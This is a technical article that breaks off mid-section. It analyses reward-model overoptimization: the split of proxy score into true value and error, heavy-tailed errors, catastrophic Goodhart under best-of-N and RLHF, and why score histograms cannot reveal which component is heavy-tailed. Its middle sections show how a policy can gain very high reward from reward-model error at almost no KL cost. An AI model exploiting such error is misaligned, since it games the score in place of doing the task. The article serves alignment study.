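# Telling heavy-tailed reward error apart from heavy-tailed true value

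## True value, proxy score, error and heavy tails

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers train it mostly on comparisons. A person or another AI system picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until preferred answers tend to get the higher number. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers use this approach because nobody can write everything people want from an answer into a single formula, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one.

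The resulting number is a proxy for what the developer cares about, such as whether a proof is valid or whether advice would help the person who asked for it. The two can differ greatly once a system optimizes the number. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that learned to play a racing video game from a badly specified reward and got a high score without finishing the course.

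### How developers optimize a score

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model that writes the answers, and a developer can select harder by raising N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, about half of the winning answers come from the top one per cent of the score distribution (1 − 0.99^64, or 47 per cent).

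Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead retrains the language model so that its ordinary answers score higher. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty, E[U(π)] − β·D_KL(π‖π₀), where U is the score, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL(π‖π₀) measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over outputs of π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under π to its probability under π₀. According to Kwa and colleagues, the penalty mainly serves to limit the damage from the reward model's errors, since a model that stays close to π₀ should mostly produce the kinds of outputs on which those errors are small.

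### The score as a sum

Write V for the true value of an output, U for its proxy score and X for the error, so that

U = V + X.

An answer worth 2 that gets a score of 5 has an error of 3. Calculating the error this way requires V and U to be in the same unit. Putting them in the same unit takes some work when one is an expert's grade and the other is a network's raw output.

The equation defines X, so it holds for any two numbers, related or not; one could compute X for an essay's quality and its word count. It does not imply that the proxy is produced by adding noise to the true value. A theorist makes a claim about the world only by adding that X has a certain distribution or that X is independent of V. Independence means that knowing how good an answer is would not help predict how far off its score is.

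### Light tails and heavy tails

Hard selection on U picks out extreme outputs, so its results depend on how often V and X take extreme values. The right tail of a random quantity Z is the probability P(Z > t) for large t. The tail is light if it falls at least as fast as some exponential, meaning P(Z > t) ≤ c·e^(−λt) for some positive c and λ, and heavy otherwise. *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013) starts from an equivalent definition, in which Z is heavy-tailed if the expectation of e^(λZ) is infinite for every positive λ. Both definitions concern only the right tail.

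The normal distribution has a very light tail because its density falls like e^(−t²/2). The exponential distribution is also light-tailed, but it is on the border with heavy-tailed distributions. These tails differ in how likely a draw that has already passed some level is to exceed it by at least one unit. For a standard normal, fewer than 1 per cent of the draws above 4 also exceed 5. For an exponential with mean 1, the share is 37 per cent at every level. For a Pareto distribution with index 3, which is heavy-tailed, 51 per cent of the draws above 4 exceed 5 and 97 per cent of those above 100 exceed 101, and the share approaches 100 per cent as the level rises.

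Most theorems need slightly more regularity than bare heaviness. A distribution on the positive numbers is subexponential if, for two independent draws Z₁ and Z₂, the ratio of P(Z₁ + Z₂ > t) to P(Z₁ > t) tends to 2 as t grows. The standard example is the lognormal, the distribution of e^Z when Z is normal. In practice the extra condition excludes little: Foss and colleagues call the heavy-tailed distributions that fail it "distinctly pathological". (Readers who come from high-dimensional statistics should beware, since "sub-exponential" there means nearly the opposite, a tail no heavier than an exponential.)

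Power-law tails are among the heavier tails in the subexponential class. For large t, P(Z > t) is proportional to t^(−a), where the exponent a is called the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Some authors instead report the inverse, 1/a, called the tail shape. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, with P(Z > t) = t^(−a) for all t above 1. A Pareto distribution with index 3 has a finite mean and variance but an infinite third moment. The lognormal is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite, so finite variance, or even finite moments of every order, does not show that a tail is light.

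The percentiles of the four examples separate quickly:

| Distribution | Tail | 99th | 99.99th | 99.9999th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | light | 2.33 | 3.72 | 4.75 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | light, at the border | 4.61 | 9.21 | 13.8 |
| Lognormal, from a standard normal | heavy, subexponential | 10.2 | 41.2 | 116 |
| Pareto, index 3, minimum 1 | heavy, power law | 4.64 | 21.5 | 100 |

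From the best draw in a hundred to the best in a million, the normal roughly doubles while the Pareto grows more than twentyfold. The Pareto's one-in-a-million value lies about 114 of its own standard deviations above its mean, against 4.75 for the normal. (Foss and colleagues use a version of the Pareto that starts at 0 instead of 1, which lowers each of its entries by exactly 1.)

A sample of ordinary size may not reveal the tail class, because tail classes describe a limit and the sample may stop well short of the region where that limit applies. In the table, the exponential and the Pareto are nearly equal at the 99th percentile, at 4.61 and 4.64, although the exponential is light-tailed and the Pareto follows a power law. The lognormal has a lighter tail than the Pareto, yet its value is still higher at one in a million. The Pareto overtakes it only at about one in three million, where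 both values are near 144, and is ahead by 215 to 181 at one in ten million.

Multiplying light-tailed variables can produce a heavy tail. Foss and colleagues show that the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, and so is the product of three normal ones. A reward model's error might therefore have a heavy tail if several moderate distortions multiply one another, even if none of them has such a tail alone. True value can be heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose proper reward is profit, and financial returns are notoriously heavy-tailed.

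Strictly speaking, a reward model cannot have heavy-tailed scores, because a network with a finite context window has a finite number of possible inputs and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call a distribution heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution models it well over the range it covers. This looser definition is the useful one for measured scores, but what counts as "large enough" depends on how strongly someone intends to select for high scores.

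### One big jump

When the sum of several independent subexponential terms is very large, it is almost always because one term is very large and the others are ordinary. Foss and colleagues call this the principle of a single big jump. For large t, the probability that the sum exceeds t equals, to leading order, the probability that the largest term does. The definition of subexponential has a factor of 2 for the same reason, since either of the two terms may be the large one.

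Two independent Pareto variables with index 3 can have a sum above 200 because one of them exceeds 200 or because both exceed 100. The probability that one exceeds 200 is about 2 × 200^(−3), or one in four million. Each exceeds 100 with a probability of one in a million, so the probability that both do is one in a trillion. A single value above 200 is therefore about 250,000 times likelier than two values above 100. The comparison reverses for two independent standard normal variables with a sum above 8. The probability that one exceeds 8 is about 1.2 × 10^(−15), while the probability that both exceed 4 is about 10^(−9), which is roughly 800,000 times higher.

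Foss and colleagues use the Weibull distributions, whose tail is e^(−t^α), to show how the heaviness of the tail affects what two independent draws contribute to their sum. They fix the sum and ask what fraction of it came from the first draw. With α = 2, a light tail, the fraction clusters around one half, and more tightly the larger the sum. With α = 1, the exponential, every fraction is equally likely whatever the sum. With α = 0.5, a heavy tail, the fraction lies near 0 or near 1 with equal probability, and it gets closer to these extremes as the sum grows.

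Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true value V and an independent error X. When both have heavy tails, an extremely high score usually comes from just one of them. Either the output is very good and scored about right, or it is ordinary and scored far too high. These two cases are equally likely only if the tails match. If one tail is clearly heavier, extreme scores nearly always come from that term.

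### What an enormous score means

Suppose a reward model scores nearly all answers to a certain prompt between −3 and 3, but scores one in ten thousand near 40. Two different situations could produce this same histogram of scores. The problem may have a brilliant solution that the language model finds once in ten thousand attempts, and the reward model scores it correctly. Then V is about 40 and X is small. Or one answer in ten thousand may contain an odd string of text that makes the reward model score it far too high, though the answer is no better than the rest. Then X is about 40 and V is ordinary.

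The difference hardly matters when only a few dozen answers are drawn. A batch of N = 64 has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing such an extreme answer. At N = 10,000 the chance is 63 per cent, and best-of-N will return the extreme answer if it is present, whether it is the discovery or the blunder. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-N until N approaches 1/δ, so results at a modest N are poor evidence about results at a large N.

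The quantity that distinguishes the two cases is the value-given-score curve, the expected true value of outputs that have a given score, E[V | U = s]. If the rare answer is a discovery, the curve shoots up at its right-hand end. If it is a blunder, the curve comes back down to the value of an ordinary answer. One can also draw the curve against rank, with u running from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and Gui and colleagues prefer this form because stretching or squeezing the score scale leaves it unchanged so long as the order of the outputs stays the same. If Q(u) is the expected true value at rank u, the expected true value of the best-of-N winner is

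∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du,

which is an average of the curve with weights that crowd toward u = 1 as N grows. So the curve contains all that one needs in order to predict what best-of-N yields on average at any N. Its far right end, where hard selection does its work, is also where outputs are scarcest.

Outputs with the same expected true value can still differ widely in their actual true value, though. If the true value V and the error X are independent and have the same distribution, symmetry makes the expected true value exactly half the score, whatever that distribution is. With normal tails, an output that scores 8 is then worth something near 4. With heavy tails, an output with a high enough score is worth either nearly the whole score or almost nothing, and half the score is only the average of these two cases.

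Kwa and colleagues determine where true value ends up as selection gets ever harder, for several combinations of tails in true value and error. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case in which true value ends up no higher than with no selection at all. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

### An objection to the split

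Some critics object to writing U = V + X because it suggests that every score contains a core of true value which error merely disturbs. They argue that in many of the failures people fear, proxy and value agree in familiar circumstances but are unrelated in unfamiliar ones. For example, smiling faces are a fair sign of happy people until somebody manufactures smiling dolls, and a human expert may judge research proposals well until one contains manipulation beyond anything the expert has met. These critics find it more natural to work with the pair (U, V) and consider the difference between them artificial.

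Despite this objection, we can still define the error as X = U − V, where U is the proxy score and V is the true value, but X may not be independent of V. For example, if U and V are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between X and V is −0.71. In this case, the error depends on the true value only because V is used to calculate it.

Defenders of the split reply that X often has a meaning of its own. It may consist of things that matter but never came up in the reward model's training data, or things that impress the raters without mattering, such as tricks that exploit them. A network trained to approximate V also tends to agree with it because of real features of the data, not by coincidence, so two unrelated functions are a poor picture of a reward model. This is a reasonable defence of the notation, but it does little to support the assumption that X and V are independent.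 Kwa and colleagues themselves write that this assumption seems to fail in practice.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) does not split the score into true value and error. It considers tasks on which every answer is right or wrong, and compares the scores of the right answers with those of the wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong answer, so for large N the outcome depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. This description and the additive one can be translated into each other. In one of the paper's cases, both groups have normally distributed scores, but the wrong answers have a lower mean and a wider spread, so with enough samples a wrong answer scores highest. In additive terms, this is a light-tailed error whose size depends on the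 true value.

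## Theory: what selecting on the score yields under each pair of tails

A simple model of hard selection keeps every output whose score U exceeds a threshold t. The average true value of the outputs that pass is E[V | U > t], and the question is how it changes as t rises. Best-of-N works much like setting t to the score that one output in N exceeds. If the average true value at a given score levels off at very high scores, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches that same level under both procedures as t and N grow.

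Suppose first that V and X are independent. An output of true value v passes if its error exceeds t − v. Among the outputs that pass, the frequency of value v is therefore proportional to its original frequency times P(X > t − v). This probability never falls as v rises, so selection cannot lower the average true value below E[V], whatever the tails. The gain in average true value depends on how fast P(X > t − v) rises with v when t is large.

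### Error with the heavier tail

Kwa and colleagues prove that E[V | U > t] returns to E[V] as t grows, their catastrophic case, if V and X are independent and three other conditions hold. The conditions are that V has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and V's tail is enough lighter than X's that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

The proof compares P(X > t − v) with P(X > t). For a heavy tail the two are nearly equal at any fixed v, because an error that must reach 995 is hardly more probable than one that must reach 1,000. Passing the threshold therefore gives almost no information about v. To make this rigorous, Kwa and colleagues choose a slowly growing bound h(t) such that the two probabilities stay nearly equal for all v between −h(t) and h(t), and then show that all other outputs contribute nothing in the limit:

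- Outputs with v below −h(t) are rare, and they need an even larger error to pass.
- Outputs with v between h(t) and t − h(t) need a large value and a large error together, which the principle of a single big jump makes negligible.
- Outputs with v above t − h(t) pass almost without help from the error. They are rare too, but each adds about t to the total, so their share has to shrink faster than 1/t.

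The last of these is the reason for p > 1. If V and X follow power laws with indices a_V and a_X, the condition becomes a_V > a_X + 1, so it isn't enough for the error to have the heavier tail.

When the gap between the indices is below 1, the average true value of the outputs that pass grows without limit as t rises. Roughly a fraction t^(−(a_V − a_X)) of these outputs score high because of their true value, and each of those is worth about t or more, so together they add something like t^(1 − (a_V − a_X)) to the average. The table shows this for a Pareto error with index 3 and Pareto values with various indices, where all the distributions start at 1.

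| Index of V | Average V without selection | Average V when U > 1,000 | Average V when U > 1,000,000 | Share above 1,000,000 that owe it to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | one in a trillion |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 | one in a million |
| 3.5 | 1.40 | 44 | 1,400 | one in a thousand |
| 3 | 1.50 | 750 | 750,000 | half |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 1,600 | 1.7 million | 999 in a thousand |

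When the true value has a tail index of 3.5, the error still has the heavier tail, and 999 of every 1,000 outputs that score above a million are ordinary outputs with enormous errors. The average true value of these high-scoring outputs is still a thousand times the average without selection, because the remaining one in every 1,000 has a true value above a million. A developer who keeps only one high-scoring output will almost certainly get an ordinary one, but keeping several thousand and checking them all will probably turn up one of the very valuable ones.

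El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same pair of power laws but track the correlation between value and score among the selected outputs. If the value has the heavier tail, this correlation tends to 1 as selection tightens. They state that if the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative before shrinking to zero. It turns negative because of how far the errors overshoot the level needed for selection. A Pareto error with index a that exceeds a high level x does so by x/(a − 1) on average. An output of value v needs an error of at least t − v to reach the threshold t, so its expected score once selected is t + (t − v)/(a − 1), which is higher when v is lower.

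Their theorem states that the correlation is negative for every gap between the indices. This requires the constant in their formula to be positive, but the constant contains the factor (gap − 1), so it is positive only for gaps above 1. For gaps between 0 and 1, the formula gives a positive correlation, which agrees with the row for index 3.5, where average value keeps rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also calculate when further selection becomes counterproductive. If true value is spread evenly over an interval and the error follows a power law, this happens once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the value's. For a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with true value, that threshold is the top 14 per cent. If the value is heavy-tailed too, selection can be much stricter before it becomes counterproductive. In their example with indices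 of 6 for the value and 2.5 for the error, and an error 256 times narrower than the value, the correlation turns negative only when selection keeps about one output in four million.

### Value with the heavier tail

Exchanging V and X in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues gives the favourable case. If V is subexponential and its tail is heavier than that of X by the same margin, E[X | U > t] approaches E[X] as t grows. Outputs with very high scores then have about the same average error as outputs in general. Their expected true value is about their expected score minus E[X], so it rises one for one with the score, and selecting on the proxy is about as good as selecting on true value.

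### Error lighter than every exponential

Kwa and colleagues show that E[V | U > t] grows without limit when errors are very light-tailed. They assume that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does when X is normal. For any level c, the proof compares outputs worth less than c with outputs worth more than c + 1. The less valuable ones need an error at least one unit larger to pass, and as t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly improbable relative to the smaller one. The share of selected outputs worth less than c therefore tends to 0.

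An exponential error is light-tailed but fails this condition, because its ratio is the same at every t. Suppose V is standard normal and X is exponential with mean 1. Then P(X > t − v) is proportional to e^v for all v below t, and reweighting a standard normal by e^v moves its mean from 0 to 1. As the threshold t rises, average true value therefore approaches 1 but never exceeds it. Light-tailed error alone does not guarantee that stricter selection keeps raising average true value without limit.

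### Three regimes when true value is bounded

True value often has a maximum. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a proof is valid or it isn't. Gui and colleagues treat this case with one quantity, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density p falls:

ψ(x) = −(d/dx) log p(x).

An output that is one unit better needs an error one unit smaller to reach the same score, and at high scores such an error is about e^ψ times more probable. If ψ(x) tends to a limit λ as x grows, then at very high scores each value v counts in proportion to its original frequency times e^(λv), and the value-given-score curve tends to

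E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

For normal errors, ψ grows without bound, and the curve rises to the maximum of V. For Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, ψ is constant, and the curve reaches a plateau between the mean and the maximum of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same plateau for evenly spread values and exponential errors. For power laws, lognormals and other heavy tails, ψ falls to 0, the weights become equal, and the curve returns to the mean of V.

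Suppose half of all answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). The share of right answers at a given score is then:

| Error | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 98.9% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

(Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails, whose tail index equals its degrees of freedom.)

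The three regimes differ in how soon a developer would notice them. With exponential tails, best-of-N approaches the plateau geometrically in N, so extra draws soon become useless. With normal errors, the remaining failures shrink more slowly than any power of N. With Student errors, the gain over random choice eventually fades like N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. Halving the remaining gain takes eight times as many draws at ν = 3 and about a billion times as many at ν = 30. For the example with half the answers right, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3, and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the error hardly changes these numbers, so the location of the peak depends mainly on the tail index.

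Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which errors are safe at every N. If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal, Laplace and logistic errors, the value-given-score curve never turns down, whatever the distribution of V. For any other error, the curve turns down on some task with two levels of value. If a power-law error replaces the normal one in any fraction η of cases, however small, the curve ends at the mean, though best-of-N hardly changes until N approaches 1/η.

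### High reward at almost no KL cost

The KL penalty in RLHF is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the score. A heavy-tailed score defeats this purpose. Kwa and colleagues prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any target score and any KL budget above zero some policy meets both. The construction moves a small probability c/t to outputs that score above t and leaves the relative frequencies within each group unchanged. The expected score rises by at least about c. The KL cost is at most about

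(c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)),

and for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost vanishes as t grows.

If scores have a Pareto distribution with index 3 and mean 1.5, increasing the probability of scores above a million from 10^(−18) to 10^(−5) raises the expected score to 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 from the original distribution. For exponential scores with mean 1, the same increase in expected score requires a KL divergence of at least 12.2. Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can raise the probability of high scores in this way, because it generates an answer token by token and the score depends only on the finished text.

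All of this holds whether the heavy tail comes from V or X, and whether or not the two are independent. The source of the tail does determine whether the new policy is any good, but the KL penalty doesn't reflect that difference. If the extreme scores belong to discoveries, the policy produces a few discoveries with almost no KL penalty, and true value rises along with the score. If V is light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues show that a small KL divergence keeps expected true value near its original level, so the score can rise sharply while true value barely changes.

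Capping the score would block the policy that scores high at a small KL divergence in both cases. That is useful if the heavy tail is error, but if it is value, the cap discards what the developer wanted. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared probability ratio and subtracts 1, would also block the policy, whose chi-squared divergence is about 10^8 in the Pareto example. But the developer would then also lose the ability to reach rare discoveries at a small KL divergence.

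The theorem proves that bad policies with a tiny KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow during training, in which case true value could also rise. They are more pessimistic about developers holding the divergence at a fixed target, because light-tailed true value is then bounded while a heavy-tailed score is not.

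For light tails they give a matching positive result: if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls to 0. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Under independence, this reweights V by e^(V/β), which favours high values more strongly as β falls. But the result needs a stronger assumption than they state. If the error is exponential with mean 1, an optimal policy exists only when β is above 1, and the average of a standard normal V rises only to 1 as β falls to 1. The claim holds if both tails are lighter than every exponential.

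### When error depends on value

The selection results so far assume that the error is equally variable for good and bad outputs. Gui and colleagues show that these results can reverse without that assumption, even when the error is normal with mean 0 at every level of value. If the error's standard deviation σ(v) varies with v, then as the score grows, the value-given-score curve tends to the level at which σ(v) is largest, even if that is the worst level. The log-probability of a score s at value v contains the term −s²/(2σ(v)²), which depends on v only through σ(v), and the term s·v/σ(v)², which favors high values. For large s the squared term dominates, and it is least negative where σ(v) is largest.

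Suppose again that half of all answers are right, and that the error has a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. Two thirds of the answers that score 2 are right, but the share falls to 45 per cent at a score of 3, 14 per cent at 4 and 1.5 per cent at 5, even though neither the error nor the value has a heavy tail. Selection on the score also fails when errors are proportional to value, so that U = V·(1 + noise), and the worst possible output is further from zero than the best. Best-of-N then converges on the worst output.

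When the error is heavy-tailed, average true value can fall without limit as the selection threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value. In their example, true value V is never positive, and −V is exponentially distributed with mean 1. For an output with true value v, the error follows a power law with tail index 3 + 1/(1 − v). The index is 4 for the best outputs, 3.1 for outputs worth −9, and closer to 3 for worse outputs. A lower index means a heavier tail, so the highest scores increasingly come from very bad outputs. However, average true value falls very slowly, roughly like −√(log t) at threshold t, and reaches −10 only at thresholds around 10^45 times the scale of the error. The example proves that average true value has no lower bound in general, but nobody would meet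 this danger in practice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to replace independence with explicit forms of dependence. In one of their two cases V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, and for large t

E[V | U > t] ≈ t·(Var(V) + c)/(Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

They assume that V has the larger variance and conclude that true value still grows without limit, while the correlation between value and score among the selected outputs falls to zero. They call this combination "benign", and it shows why that correlation is a poor way to judge a proxy. Their conclusion that dependence leaves the light-tailed case essentially unchanged relies on the variance assumption. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −t/4, and true value falls without limit even though all the variables are normal. The numerator Var(V) +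 c is the covariance of V with U, so for jointly normal variables, true value grows without limit as long as the score correlates positively with it.

In their other case, V is exponential with mean 1, X has a Pareto distribution, and outputs with values near 0 have the largest errors. Selection then drives average true value to 0, the lowest it can be. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize the surprising result that value falls faster as the threshold rises when the error has a lighter tail. This is an effect of measuring selection by the threshold rather than by the fraction of outputs kept. In their model, the average value of the selected outputs approximately equals the fraction selected, whatever the tail index, so it is about 0.01 for the top 1 per cent and about 0.001 for the top 0.1 per cent.

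Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to replacing independence with the milder condition that the error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of value. In their example, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that E[V | U > t] tends to 0.

Direct calculation gives 1 instead. An output can pass a high threshold t because V itself exceeds t, or because V lies in the noisy band and the error makes up the difference. The first probability falls like e^(−t²/2) and the second only like e^(−(t − v)²/8), so when t is large, nearly all selected outputs come from the noisy band. Within the band, higher values are more likely to pass, by a factor of roughly e^(tv/4), so as t grows the selected outputs concentrate near the band's upper edge, at V = 1. The average V among selected outputs is 0.57 at t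 = 10, 0.89 at t = 40 and 0.96 at t = 100.

The corrected limit of 1 is above the unselected average of 0, so this isn't catastrophic Goodhart in their sense. The example still refutes the milder condition, because true value stays finite, while an independent error of variance 4 would let it grow like t/5. Removing the error from the best outputs makes selection worse because they lose the chance overestimates that would have kept them ahead of mediocre ones. If the noisy band instead runs from −3 to −1, the result is catastrophic, since the same calculation gives a limit of −1, which is below the average.

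### Is independence a reasonable assumption?

The critics who object to splitting the score into value and error also think that catastrophic failure is far more likely to come from an error that depends on true value than from the independent, heavy-tailed error that the independence theorems cover.

Defenders of the theorems reply that others had already shown how optimizing one goal can damage another. They wanted to know whether selection can fail even when nothing makes the proxy conflict with true value, and it can. They also defend independence as a first approximation, since a feature that wins undeserved approval may have little effect on the output's quality. They say they found no simple alternative assumption because dependence can take so many forms.

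The reply justifies proving the theorems more than applying them. The critics worry most that selection will leave average value below where it started, which cannot happen if error and value are independent. An earlier experiment had found that optimizing small reward models eventually lowers true value, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. Their theory predicts no such decline when errors are light-tailed and independent of value, so they suspect that error and value depend on each other.

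### What has to be measured

If V and X are independent, their separate tails determine what selecting on the score yields, but predicting the result takes more than knowing whether each tail is heavy or light. For power laws, we also need to know whether the gap between the indices is above or below 1. For light tails, we need to know whether the error's tail is exponential or lighter.

Without independence, knowing both tails exactly is not enough to determine the average true value under hard selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi take true value V to be exponential with mean 1 and error X to be Pareto. With these same tails, the average of V returns to 1 as selection gets harder if V and X are independent, but falls to 0 under the form of dependence Majka and El-Mhamdi use. If X always increases with V, ranking by score is the same as ranking by value, and the average grows without limit.

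These cases differ in the value-given-score curve at high scores, so a developer who doubts that value and error are independent has to measure that curve, against either the score itself or its rank. Gui and colleagues show that when answers are either right or wrong, the curve depends only on the overall share of right answers and on how common each score is among right answers compared with wrong ones. This result requires no assumption about the error. The curve can also reveal dependence, because value and error cannot be independent if outputs above some threshold are worth less on average than outputs chosen at random.

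## Why proxy scores alone cannot say which part has the heavy tail

The tail of the proxy scores cannot show whether hard selection will work. Each score is the sum of true value and error, and swapping the two terms leaves the sum unchanged, so a heavy tail in the scores could come from either one. Developers may still be tempted to rely on the scores alone because they can collect millions of them cheaply, while trustworthy judgments of true value are slow and expensive to obtain.

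### Swapping value and error

Imagine two worlds. In world A, the true value V has a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so its tail is a power law with index 3, and the error X is standard normal and independent of V. In world B, V is standard normal and X has the Student distribution. The score U = V + X has exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so a developer who sees only scores can't tell which world produced them, however many there are. But hard selection has very different results:

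| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Their average score | Their average true value in A | Their average true value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 14.9 | 14.6 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.00011% | 150 | 150 | 0.03 |

In world A, extreme scores nearly always come from the true value. For a power law with index a, draws above a high level t average a/(a − 1) times t, so with a = 3, E[V | U > t] grows like 1.5t. In world B, extreme scores come from the error, and as t grows the average true value returns to 0, its level without selection, as the theorem of Kwa and colleagues predicts.

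Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observable data fixes it uniquely. The value-given-score curve is not identifiable from scores. At any score s,

E[V | U = s] + E[X | U = s] = s,

and the scores fix only this sum. World A assigns nearly all of a high score to the true value, and world B assigns nearly all of it to the error.

If the true value V and the error X need not be independent, the distribution of the score U = V + X does not restrict the value-given-score curve at all. For any function m, setting V = m(U) and X = U − m(U) makes the curve equal to m and leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. For example, a reward model whose score always equals the true value can have the same histogram of scores as one whose score is always the negative of the true value.

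Some selection rules, such as Best-of-Tails (cited by Gui and colleagues), use only the tail of the scores to set how far to trust the highest ones. Any such rule selects equally hard in world A, where hard selection is right, and in world B, where it achieves nothing.

The problem also arises when every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose half the answers to a problem have normally distributed scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the other half have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With enough scores, a statistician could recover both distributions from the pooled histogram, but could not tell which group contains the right answers. If the right answers are the narrow group, 90 per cent of the answers that score 4 are right, but only 2 per cent of those that score 8. If they are the wide group, the figures are 10 and 98 per cent. As N grows, best-of-N accuracy rises and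 then falls in the first case, and falls and then rises in the second.

Yano and colleagues estimate the number of draws at which the wide group catches up as

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Here the formula gives 90 whichever group is right, because swapping the labels leaves it unchanged. (It is a rough guide. It approximates the largest of n standard normal draws by √(2 log n), which is too high for moderate n, and the typical best scores of the two groups actually draw level at about 500 answers from each.)

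### When both tails have the same index

Suppose V and X are independent and have power-law tails with the same index a, so that for large t, P(V > t) ≈ c_V·t^(−a) and P(X > t) ≈ c_X·t^(−a). The principle of a single big jump gives the tail of the score U. For any small ε > 0, the score exceeds t if one term exceeds (1 + ε)t and the other stays above −εt. The second condition almost always holds for large t, so P(U > t) is at least about (c_V + c_X)·((1 + ε)t)^(−a).

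In the other direction, a score above t requires either that one term exceeds (1 − ε)t or that both exceed εt. The probability that both do is about c_V·c_X·(εt)^(−2a), which is negligible next to t^(−a). So P(U > t) is at most about (c_V + c_X)·((1 − ε)t)^(−a). As ε shrinks, the two bounds meet:

P(U > t) ≈ (c_V + c_X)·t^(−a).

The tail of the scores thus reveals the index a and the sum of the constants. The result of selection depends on how that sum divides. Among outputs with very high scores, a share

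w = c_V / (c_V + c_X)

owe their scores to their true value, and for a above 1,

E[V | U > t] ≈ w·(a/(a − 1))·t.

Modest differences in scale change this share greatly, because stretching a variable by a factor k multiplies its constant by k^a. Suppose the true value V is a Pareto variable with index 3, and the error X is an independent Pareto variable with the same index and twice the scale. Then c_X is eight times c_V, w is 1/9, and outputs that score above 1,000 are worth about 170 on average. If the true value has the larger scale instead, the scores have the same distribution, but w is 8/9 and outputs that score above 1,000 are worth about 1,330 on average.

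In this example, even a developer who knew the two scales would be left with two possible values of w. With some distributions, the scores don't narrow down w at all. A random variable Z has a symmetric stable distribution with index a and scale σ if its characteristic function is E[e^(isZ)] = exp(−|σs|^a). For a between 1 and 2, the distribution has a power-law tail with index a, a finite mean and an infinite variance.

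If V and X are independent and both stable with this index, the score is stable too, and its scale satisfies σ_U^a = σ_V^a + σ_X^a. Any split of σ_U^a between value and error gives the same distribution of scores. The value-given-score curve is exactly the line w·s, where w is the value's share of σ_U^a, so every slope from 0 to 1 is compatible with the same scores. Setting a = 2 gives the normal distribution, with w equal to the true value's share of the variance. The ambiguity therefore exists for light tails as well, although there it affects how fast selection raises true value rather than whether it does.

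If V and X have different indices, the scores have the smaller index, because the heavier tail dominates. We can't tell from the scores alone which of the two it belongs to. The other index is also hard to estimate from the scores, even though the result of selection depends on the gap between the two. In the earlier example of a Pareto error with index 3, lowering the true value's index from 5 to 3.5 multiplies the average true value of outputs that score above a million by over a thousand, but changes the probability of such a score by only about one part in a thousand.

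### What a light-tailed score rules out

A light-tailed score is more informative. If V and X are independent, then for any c,

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > −c)·P(X > t + c),

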